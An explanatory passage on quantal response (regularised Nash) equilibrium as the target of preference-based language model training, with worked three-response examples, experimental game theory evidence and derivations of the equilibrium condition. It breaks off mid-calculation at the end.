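# Quantal response equilibrium as the target of learning from pairwise comparisons

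## Pairwise comparisons as a game between policies

Developers of language models often train them on pairwise comparisons. A person, or another model acting as judge, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. People find this easier than scoring a single answer. The usual way to train on many such choices is to fit a numerical reward to the answers and train the model to produce answers with a high reward. Another method treats the comparisons as the payoffs of a game. Two players each choose how to answer the prompt, the judge compares their answers, and the player with the preferred answer wins. The goal of training is then to reach an equilibrium of this game. In practice, the game also penalizes both players for moving away from a starting model. With this penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium. Much of the literature calls it a quantal response equilibrium,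 a term from economics for play in which players are more likely to choose better options but never certain to.

### Responses and policies

Fix one prompt, say a request to summarise a news story, and let Y be a finite set of possible answers. A real model can write an enormous number of answers, but three, a, b and c, are enough to show the main ideas. A policy π is a probability distribution over Y, so π(a) is the probability of answering with a. A language model is a policy because it samples its answers from such a distribution. The notation follows *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* by Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), which also fixes the prompt and omits it from the formulas.

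It is convenient to write a policy through its logits, a vector θ with one real number per response:

π(y) = exp(θ_y) / Σ exp(θ_y′), where the sum runs over all responses y′ in Y.

If the logits for a, b and c are (0.69, 0, 0), then a gets about twice the weight of b or c, since exp(0.69) is about 2, and the policy is about (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The policy depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit, for example, multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor and leaves the policy unchanged.

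Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, with logits θ_ref. This is typically the model as it stands after fine-tuning on example answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a policy π has moved from it:

KL(π||π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

The divergence is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference gives each of the three responses probability 1/3. The policy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) then has a divergence of about 0.06, while a policy that always answers a has a divergence of log 3, or about 1.10. Training subtracts a penalty from the policy's win rate equal to β times the divergence, where β is a positive constant. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so at β = 1 no improvement in win rate could offset the penalty for moving from the reference to always answering a. At β = 0.1 that penalty is only about 0.11.

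### The preference matrix

Let P(y,y′) be the probability that the judge prefers y to y′. When the judge is a population, this is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, argue for reading it instead as one decision maker's degree of belief that y is the better response, which doesn't change the arithmetic.

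In the running example, judges prefer response a to b 80% of the time, b to c 70%, and c to a 60%. Each entry below is the probability that the row's response beats the column's.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **b** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **c** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The judge has to pick one of the two responses, so P(y,y′) + P(y′,y) = 1 for every pair, and a response against itself counts as one half. Transposing a matrix swaps each entry with its mirror image across the diagonal. Adding P to its transpose therefore gives sums such as 0.8 + 0.2 and 0.4 + 0.6 off the diagonal and 0.5 + 0.5 on it, so every entry of the resulting matrix is 1.

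Multiplying P by a policy π gives the vector Pπ of each response's win rate against that policy. Against an opponent who picks uniformly at random, a wins (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.4)/3, or about 57% of the time, and b and c each win about 47%. Averaging these win rates over a second policy gives the rate at which the second policy beats the first. A policy wins exactly half the time against itself, whatever P is, because the two players are interchangeable and their win rates add up to 1.

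### Reward scores and cycles

The usual way to turn comparisons into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score r(y) and assumes that

P(y,y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response has a 50% chance of beating one with the same score and an 80% chance of beating one whose score is 1.39 lower. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out that a general preference matrix on n responses has n(n−1)/2 free entries. The Bradley–Terry model has only n−1 parameters, so a hundred responses require 99 numbers instead of 4,950.

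The Bradley–Terry model rules out cycles, because y beats y′ more than half the time exactly when r(y) is larger than r(y′). The running example would need r(a) above r(b), r(b) above r(c) and r(c) above r(a), which is impossible. The misfit is large. Odds multiply along a chain in this model, so 80% for a over b (odds of 4 to 1) and 70% for b over c (odds of 7 to 3) imply odds of 28 to 3 for a over c, or about 90%, whereas the true figure in the example is 40%.

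Cycles do not require confused judges. Take three people whose rankings, best first, are abc, bca and cab. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. This is the Condorcet paradox, which voting theorists have studied since the eighteenth century. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves the matching result for rewards: if no pair is tied, scores that agree with the majority on every pair exist if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. (The running example is in fact a little more cyclic than voting alone can make it. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", so pooled rankings give three probabilities that sum to at most 2. The example's sum to 2.1, which would take some judges who go round in circles themselves. Its numbers are there for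 the arithmetic.)

There is little human data on how often real judgements cycle, because few datasets compare several responses to a single prompt. In the *TASTE* (2026) dataset, five professional designers compared four AI-generated designs for each prompt. No designer's own choices contained a cycle, but their majority votes on overall preference cycled on 15% of prompts, and their votes on narrower criteria such as typography or colour cycled on 6% to 15%. This is weak evidence that group preferences are cyclic, since five designers who ranked at random would produce cycles on 21% of prompts. *TASTE* attributes the cycles to noise around a weak order that the designers share, which is hard to dispute with only five voters.

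Votes on moral questions look more divided. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted a mixture of rankings to human answers from the Moral Machine, a survey about which of two people a runaway car should hit. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, favors children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favors doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. Rankings that differ this much can produce the cycles of Condorcet's paradox, but they don't always.

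That study mainly examined models acting as judges, and its evidence about them is stronger. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight language models to compare every pair among 50 items on four different tasks, with varied wording and with the items in both orders. They tested a condition that Bradley–Terry implies: if i usually beats j and j usually beats k, then i should beat k at least as often as the higher of those two win rates. In nearly every case, the models violated this condition by more than sampling noise could explain, and the violations persisted when the wording and order stayed fixed. Some of the violations were cycles. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Similar violations appeared when the models compared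 the populations of cities, where a correct order exists, so some of the violations are errors rather than clashes of values.

Stronger judges seem to cycle less. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent studies of model judges and finds that intransitivity is common and worse in weaker judges. In an earlier experiment, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had two OpenAI models compare the outputs of three systems at a time. GPT-4-Turbo gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on the trio, and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21% to 23%. When GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were averaged over all instructions, no outright cycle remained among the 20 systems. Human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, show a similar pattern. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using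 Dueling Feedback* (2026), GPT-4 beats every other selected model in those votes, although stricter consistency conditions fail.

These last two results rank whole systems over many prompts, and averaging can hide cycles that exist on single prompts. Still, the better-supported claim is that the Bradley–Terry formula often gives the wrong probabilities and occasionally the wrong order. Saying that preferences usually cycle would overstate the evidence.

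### The preference game

One option is to keep P and drop the reward. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024; first posted in December 2023) proposed this for language models. The method first trains a preference model without the Bradley–Terry assumption. The model takes two responses and outputs the probability that a person prefers the first. The method then looks for a policy that does well against every other policy under that model.

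Two players pick policies π and π′. The first player's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′, and the second player's payoff is 1 minus that, so this is a constant-sum game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that one exists. Since the players are interchangeable, both can use the same policy π*, and the equilibrium condition is then that no policy beats π* more than half the time. It is enough to check that no single response does, because a policy's win rate against π* is an average of the win rates of its responses. Voting theorists call such a policy a maximal lottery.

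If some response beats each of the others more than half the time, the equilibrium is to play it always. The running example has no such response. A player who always answers a loses to c 60% of the time, one who always answers b loses to a 80% of the time, and one who always answers c loses to b 70% of the time. The equilibrium has to mix, and the right mixture is π* = (1/3, 1/6, 1/2). The win rates against it are:

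- a: 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.8 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.167 + 0.133 + 0.200 = 0.5
- b: 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1/6 + 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.067 + 0.083 + 0.350 = 0.5
- c: 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 1/6 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.200 + 0.050 + 0.250 = 0.5

Every response wins exactly half the time against π*, so every policy does too, and neither player can gain by deviating. π* is also the only equilibrium policy. Against any other equilibrium policy, π* would win exactly half the time, and no response could win more than half. Since π* uses all three responses, each would have to win exactly half the time. The other policy would therefore satisfy the same three equations as π*, which have only one solution.

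In a three-way cycle, each response's weight is proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two. Response c gets half the probability because the margin between a and b is the largest. Response a gets only a third, even though it has the best average record.

Munos and colleagues argued that such mixtures suit a divided population better than a reward does. Their example has three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and three types of people. Type 1 prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 prefers y₃ to y₂. Each type is indifferent on the other pairs. With population shares of 30%, 35% and 35%, a policy that maximises a Bradley–Terry reward always answers y₁, while the Nash policy plays the three responses with probabilities 35%, 35% and 30%. If the shares change to 40%, 30% and 30%, the reward-maximising policy switches entirely to y₂, while the Nash policy shifts only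 to 30%, 30% and 40%. The difference is largest when there is no penalty for leaving the reference policy, since a penalty smooths the reward-based policy as well.

Munos and colleagues also add a KL penalty to the game, which penalises each player for diverging from π_ref. The equilibrium is then the quantal response equilibrium, whose logits are the reference logits plus 1/β times each response's win rate against the policy itself. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work that followed and describes the aim as changing from maximising an unobserved utility to finding a policy that no rival dominates.

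All of this assumes that P is available, but in practice developers have to estimate it from a limited set of human labels. Formenti and colleagues warn that a policy trained against the estimate can drift towards responses that the estimate overrates. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) therefore distinguishes the true matrix, which determines how good a policy is, from an imperfect one, which is the only one an algorithm can query.

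A small error in estimating P can change the Nash equilibrium a great deal. Suppose 25 people compare c with a in the running example. Each chooses c with probability 60%, but there is about a 15% chance that fewer than half of them choose it. If that happens and the other two estimates are accurate, a appears to beat both b and c, the cycle disappears, and the estimated Nash equilibrium is to answer a every time. In the true game, that policy loses to c 60% of the time. Which policy should training aim at when noisy comparisons are the only evidence about P?

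## Quantal response equilibrium in game theory

One candidate for the target of learning is quantal response equilibrium, which economists developed to describe how people who make mistakes play games. In laboratory games, people rarely play the Nash equilibrium exactly, but they make mistakes that lower their payoff slightly more often than mistakes that lower it a lot. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) defines an equilibrium in which each player chooses in this way and expects the other players to do the same.

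### From noisy choices to the logit formula

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace quantal response to experiments in which psychologists asked people which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. People were nearly always right when the difference was large and did little better than guessing when it was small. Economists replaced brightness and loudness with expected payoff. A quantal response function takes the expected payoffs of a player's actions and returns a probability for each action.

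One way to get such a function is to add random errors to the payoffs. Suppose action j has expected payoff u_j, but the player perceives u_j + ε_j/λ, where ε_j is a random error and λ is the precision. A higher λ makes the errors matter less. The player picks the action with the highest perceived payoff. In the logit version, the errors are independent and all follow the extreme value distribution with cumulative distribution function F(x) = exp(−e^(−x)).

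The player picks j when ε_k is less than ε_j + λ(u_j − u_k) for every other action k. If ε_j equals x, this happens with probability equal to the product of F(x + λ(u_j − u_k)) over those other actions. Averaging over x gives

p_j = ∫ e^(−x) exp(−S e^(−x)) dx = 1/S, with S = Σ exp(λ(u_k − u_j)),

where the sum runs over all actions k, including j. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/S by exp(λu_j) gives the logit response:

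p_j = exp(λu_j) / Σ exp(λu_k).

If one of two actions has a payoff 1 higher than the other, a player with λ = 0.2 picks it 55% of the time and a player with λ = 2 picks it 88% of the time. Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change these probabilities. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ.

The same formula also describes a player who makes no errors at all. Let this player choose the whole distribution p and receive the expected payoff plus H(p)/λ, where H(p) = −Σ p_j log p_j is the entropy of p. Entropy is zero when the player always takes one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. Write q for the logit response and Z for the sum in its denominator, so that u_j = (log q_j + log Z)/λ. Substituting this into the player's objective gives

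Σ p_j u_j + H(p)/λ = (log Z)/λ − KL(p||q)/λ.

The term with Z doesn't depend on p, and the divergence is zero only when p = q, so the logit response is the unique best choice. *Homogeneity Bias*, a paper about players with different error rates, mentions a related model by Mattsson and Weibull (2002) in which players maximise perfectly but must spend effort to carry out the strategy they want. This can also lead to logit responses.

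### Equilibrium as a fixed point

In a game, each action's payoff depends on what the other players do, including their mistakes. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities, one distribution per player, in which each distribution is the quantal response to the others. Players still sometimes choose badly, but they have correct beliefs about how often the other players do.

A quantal response equilibrium always exists in a finite game. Any set of choice probabilities determines the expected payoffs, and the players' quantal responses to those payoffs give a new set of probabilities. This map from old probabilities to new ones is continuous and sends the set of possible probabilities into itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point, which is an equilibrium. In the logit version, each player chooses all actions with equal probability at λ = 0. McKelvey and Palfrey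 showed that the equilibria approach Nash equilibria as λ goes to infinity, although they need not approach every Nash equilibrium of the game.

A game can have several quantal response equilibria at the same λ. Goeree and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two people each choose high effort (two units) or low effort (one unit). Each person earns 1 for every unit of the lower of the two efforts and pays 0.4 for every unit of their own. If the other person chooses high effort with probability p, then high effort pays p − 0.4 more than low effort, and a logit equilibrium must satisfy

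p = σ(λ(p − 0.4)).

At λ = 10 this equation has three solutions, at about 2%, 33% and 99.7%. High effort by one person makes high effort worthwhile for the other, so two people who expect high effort from each other will usually choose it, and the same is true of low effort. At λ = 1 choices depend too weakly on payoffs for this to happen, and there is only one solution, at 53%.

McKelvey and Palfrey selected one Nash equilibrium in almost every game by starting from equal probabilities at λ = 0 and following the equilibrium as λ rises. In the effort game, this path leads to both people choosing high effort. Preference learning with a KL penalty doesn't need a selection rule, because its game has only one equilibrium for every positive β.

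### Matching pennies in the laboratory

Jack Ochs ran an experiment in 1995 that separates the two concepts well. A row player chooses up or down, and a column player chooses left or right. Row wins a prize at up-left or down-right. Otherwise, column wins a prize of 1. Row's prize is 1 for down-right and, depending on the version, 1, 4 or 9 for up-left.

In the Nash equilibrium, row chooses up exactly half the time whatever row's prize is, since otherwise column would strictly prefer one side. Only column adjusts to a larger prize, choosing left 50% of the time when the prize is 1, 20% when it is 4 and 10% when it is 9. In a logit equilibrium, column doesn't cut back on left enough to offset the larger prize, so row chooses up more than half the time.

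Sixteen people took part in each version, keeping the same role and playing randomly chosen opponents over more than 50 rounds. In *Doing statistical game theory*, Turocy (2016) reproduced McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates for the version with a prize of 4, where the Nash equilibrium probabilities are 50% for up and 20% for left. Payoffs in the fits are in 1982 US cents.

| Rounds | Up, observed | Up, logit fit | Left, observed | Left, logit fit | Fitted λ |
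|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 1.85 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 39.3% | 40.5% | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 61.4% | 30.2% | 30.1% | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 28.5% | 20.0% | effectively infinite |

For 48 rounds, column players chose left far more often than the Nash equilibrium predicts, and the logit fit is within two percentage points of the observed frequency. Row players also drifted towards up, but the fit for them is poor in the first 16 rounds, when their choices were closer to the Nash equilibrium. In the last four rounds they chose up less than half the time, which no value of λ can produce. The table also makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because each block of rounds has its own λ.

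The model fits less well when all three of Ochs's versions share one error parameter. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, fitted it this way and found that it overstates how much the larger prize affects people's choices. The fit improved when they allowed for risk aversion, even though Ochs had paid people in lottery tickets to remove its effect.

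More convincing evidence comes from an experiment by Monica Capra and colleagues, who fixed λ beforehand using an estimate from an earlier experiment on a different game. They had pairs of sellers choose prices between 60 and 160. The cheaper seller sold one unit, and the other had to match the lower price and sold only a fraction of a unit. Slightly undercutting the other seller always raises profit, so the Nash price is 60 whatever the fraction. The average price was just under 70 when the fraction was 0.2, but 121 when it was 0.8. The logit equilibrium predicts averages of 78 and 128. These are slightly high, but they capture the large difference between two treatments with the same Nash equilibrium.

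Other predictions have fared worse. Since doubling all payoffs is equivalent to doubling λ, higher stakes should change behaviour in a predictable way. In *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000), McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber found little support for this, though a version with a different λ for each person fitted better. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) reports that the same λ can't easily explain behaviour in two asymmetric matching pennies games from another well-known set of experiments.

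The assumption of correct beliefs is also doubtful. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, asked people several times what they expected their opponents to do, without feedback in between. Most people's answers varied, and this noise in beliefs explained the data as well as noise in choices did. In the experiments in *M Equilibrium* (2018), beliefs also differed between people and from what people actually chose. Quantal response equilibrium often correctly predicts the direction in which people depart from Nash equilibrium, but its explanation of why they depart is at best incomplete.

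### Can the theory be wrong?

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that the errors in the general version of the model can be adjusted to fit any behaviour, so the model may fit well for that reason alone. For any finite game and any pattern of play that gives every action some probability, there are errors with mean zero that make the pattern a quantal response equilibrium. This remains true if the errors must be independent across actions, or if they must all have the same distribution. Imposing both conditions rules out some behaviour, and nearly all applications impose both.

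Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, give an example in which payoff errors average zero but the player usually picks the worse action. One action pays 1 and the other pays 2. The better action has no error, and the worse one has an error of +2 with probability 90% and −18 with probability 10%. The player therefore picks the worse action 90% of the time.

Haile and colleagues didn't regard this as an argument against the concept itself. Their target was the habit of treating a good fit in a single game as evidence. The 2005 paper by Goeree and colleagues responds by putting conditions directly on the response function, whatever the errors behind it:

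- Every action has positive probability.
- Probabilities vary smoothly with payoffs.
- Raising one action's payoff, with the others fixed, raises its probability.
- An action with a higher payoff has a higher probability than one with a lower payoff.

They call an equilibrium of such responses a regular quantal response equilibrium. The logit response meets all four conditions.

In Ochs's game with a prize of 4, these conditions rule out 85% of the possible combinations of choice probabilities. Up pays row more than down whenever column chooses left more than 20% of the time, so row must then choose up more than half the time. Right then pays column more, so column must choose left less than half the time. If column instead chose left less than 20% of the time, row would favour down, and column would have to choose left more than half the time, a contradiction. In every regular equilibrium,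 therefore, row chooses up between 50% and 100% of the time and column chooses left between 20% and 50% of the time. Ochs's first 48 rounds fall inside this region and the last four fall outside it. Goeree and colleagues also proved that, for any regular response function, row must choose up more often as the prize for up-left rises.

The theory has also failed such a test. Goeree and colleagues (2002) designed a matching pennies game in which each player has a safe action and a risky one. If players care only about expected money, the column player must choose the risky action at least half the time in any regular equilibrium. Column players chose it 35% of the time overall, and less than half the time in each of the six sessions. Adding risk aversion to the model made it fit the data. The restricted theory is therefore testable, although researchers can still make it fit by adding a parameter.

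The fourth condition is also a substantive restriction. The 2005 paper describes three actions that pay 1, 2 and 3, where the errors on the worst action vary far more than those on the others. The player then picks the worst action about half the time and the middle one almost never. Such unequal errors aren't absurd, though Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people behave this way.

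### From describing people to training policies

Researchers estimate λ from people's choices in an experiment to summarise how they behaved. In preference learning, a designer instead chooses the penalty weight β, and the resulting policy can be random even if nobody makes a mistake.

The entropy form explains why the formula is the same. The divergence of a policy from the uniform distribution over n responses is log n minus the policy's entropy, so penalising divergence from a uniform reference policy is the same as rewarding entropy, and the resulting policy is the logit response with λ = 1/β. If the reference isn't uniform, its logits are added to λ times the win rates, which multiplies each response's weight by π_ref(y).

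The trained policy also responds smoothly to win rates, as a quantal response does to payoffs. Suppose two responses have win rates of 51% and 49% against some opponent. A policy that only maximised its win rate would always choose the first, and a small estimation error that swapped the two numbers would make it always choose the second. With β = 0.1, the odds of choosing the first over the second are about 1.22 times the reference odds, a factor of exp(0.2). After a swap, they would be lower than the reference odds by the same factor. Haile and colleagues mention an interpretation of quantal response equilibrium in which the errors only serve to smooth best responses. This interpretation needs no theory of human error, and it is the one that suits training.

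Quantal response equilibrium assumes that players have correct beliefs about their opponents' strategies. This assumption is doubtful for people but easier to justify for a policy trained on pairwise comparisons. At equilibrium the policy's opponent is a copy of itself, so the training algorithm can sample from the policy to find out what the opponent does. The algorithm still has to estimate the win rates.

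If the reference is not uniform, however, the policy can give a higher probability to an action with a lower payoff. Suppose the reference gives response b ten times the probability of response a, and β = 1. Win rates can differ by at most 1, so the penalised policy can improve a's odds against b by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. Response b therefore remains more likely even if judges always prefer a. Recovering a logit equilibrium in McKelvey and Palfrey's sense requires changing the game by adding β log π_ref(y) to each player's payoff for answering y. Responses with higher payoffs are then more likely again, but those payoffs now depend partly on the reference probabilities.

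The behavioural justification doesn't apply to training a language model. Ochs's experiment is evidence about how people respond to prizes, which gives no reason to prefer β = 0.1 to β = 1. The values of λ and β aren't comparable either, because the λ fitted to his data applies to payoffs in 1982 cents, while β applies to win rates, which are probabilities. A particular β has to be justified by its effect on the trained model, such as whether it keeps the policy away from responses that the estimated preferences overrate.

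Once the penalty counts as part of the payoff, each policy is an exact best response to the other, so the pair is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the penalised game. Munos and colleagues, among others, therefore call the target a regularised Nash equilibrium. This name and "quantal response equilibrium" refer to the same policy, and either can mislead. Readers may take "quantal response" to mean that the model is imitating human mistakes, or "regularised Nash" to mean that no response beats the policy more than half the time, which is generally false once there is a penalty.

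In preference learning, noisy human choices enter through the matrix P. The Bradley–Terry model is a logit response with two options, in which an annotator perceives each response's reward score with some error and picks the one that seems higher. An entry of 80% in P may reflect such errors, real disagreement between annotators, or both. The penalty weight β measures neither. Even if every annotator always prefers a to b and c, a penalised policy gives b and c some probability, provided the reference does. If annotators prefer a to each of the others only 51% of the time, a policy with β close enough to zero still answers a almost every time. A designer therefore can't determine how random the policy should be by measuring how inconsistent the annotators are.

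## The equilibrium condition, step by step

The reference policy and the preference matrix determine the equilibrium once β is fixed. Its logits satisfy a single equation, derived from each player's best response to the other.

### The penalised game

The first player picks a policy π₁, the second picks π₂, and the first player's payoff is

V(π₁, π₂) = π₁ᵀPπ₂ − β KL(π₁||π_ref) + β KL(π₂||π_ref).

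The term π₁ᵀPπ₂ is π₁'s win rate against π₂. The second player receives 1 − V(π₁, π₂), which is π₂'s win rate against π₁ with the two penalties swapped. Each player's penalty for deviating from the reference policy is therefore subtracted from their own payoff and added to their opponent's. The added amount doesn't change what a player should do, because it depends only on the opponent's policy, but it keeps the game constant-sum, with payoffs adding up to 1. When both players use the same policy, the penalties cancel and each player receives 1/2.

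Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A preference model may be more accurate on responses like those the reference policy produces, especially if the model was trained on that policy's responses. The reference policy may also be one that developers already know to be safe.

In the running example with a uniform reference and β = 0.1, if the second player stays at the reference, a first player who always answers *a* wins 56.7% of comparisons but incurs a penalty of 0.110. That leaves 0.457, less than the 0.5 from staying at the reference. The milder policy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) wins only 51.7% of comparisons, but its penalty is just 0.006, which leaves 0.511.

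### From best responses to the condition

To find the best policy against a given π₂, write w = Pπ₂ for the responses' win rates against it. The fine that the second player pays doesn't depend on π₁, so the first player maximises

Σ π₁(y) [w(y) − β log(π₁(y)/π_ref(y))].

The substitution that produced the logit response turns this into a constant minus β KL(π₁||q), where

q(y) = π_ref(y) exp(w(y)/β) / Z,

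and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first player therefore has one best response, q, whose logits are

θ₁ = θ_ref + Pπ₂/β + C₁.

Here C₁ is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect the policy. Against the uniform reference in the example, the best response is to answer a with probability 57.6% and b and c with probability 21.2% each, which gives a payoff of 0.512.

The second player wants V to be small. The same calculation, with signs reversed, gives

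θ₂ = θ_ref − Pᵀπ₁/β + C₂′.

Entry y of Pᵀπ₁ is the rate at which π₁ beats y. Every entry of P + Pᵀ is 1 and the probabilities in π₁ add up to 1, so this rate equals 1 minus y's own win rate against π₁. Replacing Pᵀπ₁ by 1 − Pπ₁ turns the equation into

θ₂ = θ_ref + Pπ₁/β + C₂, with C₂ = C₂′ − 1/β.

Both players now follow the same rule: start from the reference logits and add each response's win rate against the opponent, divided by β. A policy that is the best response to itself therefore gives an equilibrium when both players use it. Zhou and colleagues write the condition for such a policy as

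θ* = θ_ref + Pπ*/β + C,

and set C to zero, since it doesn't affect the policy.

The condition doesn't give π* directly, because π* appears on both sides. For example, the best response to the uniform reference isn't an equilibrium. Responses b and c each win 46.7% against the reference, but against the new policy, which gives response a more often, c wins 51.5% and b wins 37.0%. An opponent should therefore favour c over b, which changes the best response again. Solving the equation generally requires an iterative algorithm.

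The form of the condition depends on two things, as Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*. The first is the identity that every entry of P + Pᵀ is 1. Without it, the second player's equation would not turn into the first player's. A judge who tends to pick whichever answer comes first would break the identity unless developers average over both orders. The second is the KL penalty, which produces the logarithms. A penalty on the squared distance between the two policies would instead add win rates to the probabilities themselves and could push some probabilities to zero.

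With the KL penalty, a response has positive probability at equilibrium exactly when it has positive probability under the reference. Giving weight to any other response would make the divergence infinite.

The derivation also assumes that players can choose any probability distribution over the responses. A neural network can represent only some distributions, so the condition describes the target of training, which the network may not be able to reach exactly.

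### Comparing two responses

The constant disappears when the condition for one response is subtracted from the condition for another. For any two responses y and y′ that the reference can produce,

log(π*(y)/π*(y′)) = log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)) + [(Pπ*)_y − (Pπ*)_y′]/β.

The equilibrium changes the log-odds between two responses by the difference in their win rates, divided by β. An advantage of ten percentage points in win rate therefore multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, at β = 0.1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.01. This equation holds for every pair of responses if and only if the full equilibrium condition holds, and checking it for one pair requires no sum over all possible responses. Zhou and colleagues build their training loss from this pairwise equation.

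A related question is which responses become more likely than they were under the reference. The condition says that (Pπ*)_y equals β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. Averaging both sides over π* determines the constant: the left side becomes 1/2, since a policy wins half the time against itself, and the logarithm averages to KL(π*||π_ref). Hence

(Pπ*)_y = 1/2 − β KL(π*||π_ref) + β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)).

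A response is more probable under π* than under π_ref exactly when its win rate against π* is above 1/2 − β KL(π*||π_ref). This threshold is slightly below one half, so a response can lose slightly more than half of its comparisons with the equilibrium policy and still gain probability.

### Why there is only one solution

At least one solution exists, by the same fixed-point argument that gives quantal response equilibria in general.

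To see that there is only one, suppose that π and π′, with logits θ and θ′, both satisfy the condition. Subtracting one equation from the other removes θ_ref:

β(θ − θ′) = P(π − π′) + constant.

Multiply each entry by π(y) − π′(y) and add up over all responses. The constant drops out, because the differences π(y) − π′(y) sum to zero. Logits equal log probabilities up to a constant, so for the same reason the left side becomes

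β Σ (π(y) − π′(y)) (log π(y) − log π′(y)) = β [KL(π||π′) + KL(π′||π)].

The right side becomes (π − π′)ᵀP(π − π′), which expands into four win rates:

- π against itself, which is 1/2
- π′ against itself, which is 1/2
- minus π against π′
- minus π′ against π.

The last two win rates add up to 1, so the total is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1 = 0. The two divergences therefore sum to zero. Neither can be negative, so both are zero and π = π′.

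The same cancellation rules out an equilibrium in which the players use different policies. Subtracting their two best-response equations gives β(θ₁ − θ₂) = P(π₂ − π₁) plus a constant. Multiplying by π₁ − π₂ again then shows that β times the sum of two divergences is zero. Munos and colleagues proved uniqueness when they introduced the penalised game, using an argument that handles both players at once and involves four divergences.

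The argument works for every positive β and for both cyclic and transitive preferences, but it requires a constant-sum game. In the effort game, two people both gain by working equally hard. If p and p′ are the probabilities of high effort in two solutions, the same steps give λ(p − p′)² instead of zero. That quantity can be positive, which is why the effort game can have three equilibria at λ = 10.

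Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) extend the result to conversations in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. Their model speaks several times before a judge compares two finished conversations. At each turn, the equilibrium still multiplies the reference probability of a reply by an exponential. The exponent contains the chance that the finished conversation wins, minus the expected penalties from that turn on, all divided by the penalty weight. They prove uniqueness differently, by showing that their training algorithm produces a sequence of policies that converges to every equilibrium of the game. Since a sequence can't converge to two different policies, there is only one equilibrium.

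### A solution with two responses

With only two responses, the equation has an exact solution. Suppose judges prefer y to y′ with probability p, and the opponent answers y with probability s. The win rates are

- y: s/2 + (1 − s)p
- y′: s(1 − p) + (1 − s)/2.

Their difference is p − 1/2, whatever s is. If the opponent answers y more often, both win rates fall by the same amount when p is above one half. The log-odds of y therefore move by

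(p − 1/2)/β

from their reference value. For p = 0.7, β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the log-odds go from 0 to 2, and the equilibrium answers y with probability σ(2), or about 88%.

The quantal response equilibrium depends on the strength of the preference, whereas the Nash equilibrium depends only on which response wins more often. At p = 0.51 the equilibrium probability of y is 52.5%, and at p = 1 it is 99.3%. If the reference gives y a probability of only 10%, the log-odds start at −2.20. A preference of p = 0.7 raises them to −0.20, so the equilibrium probability of y is 45%.

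### A solution with three responses

In the three-response example, win rates do depend on the opponent. With a uniform reference, the condition for pairs simplifies to

log(π*(a)/π*(c)) = (6π*(b) − 1)/(10β)

log(π*(b)/π*(c)) = (2 − 6π*(a))/(10β).

More use of b by the opponent helps a relative to c, because a usually beats b and c usually loses to it. More use of a hurts b relative to c, for the corresponding reason. Together with the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, these equations determine the policy. At β = 0.1 the numerical solution is

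π* = (0.4374, 0.1962, 0.3664).

The win rates against this policy are

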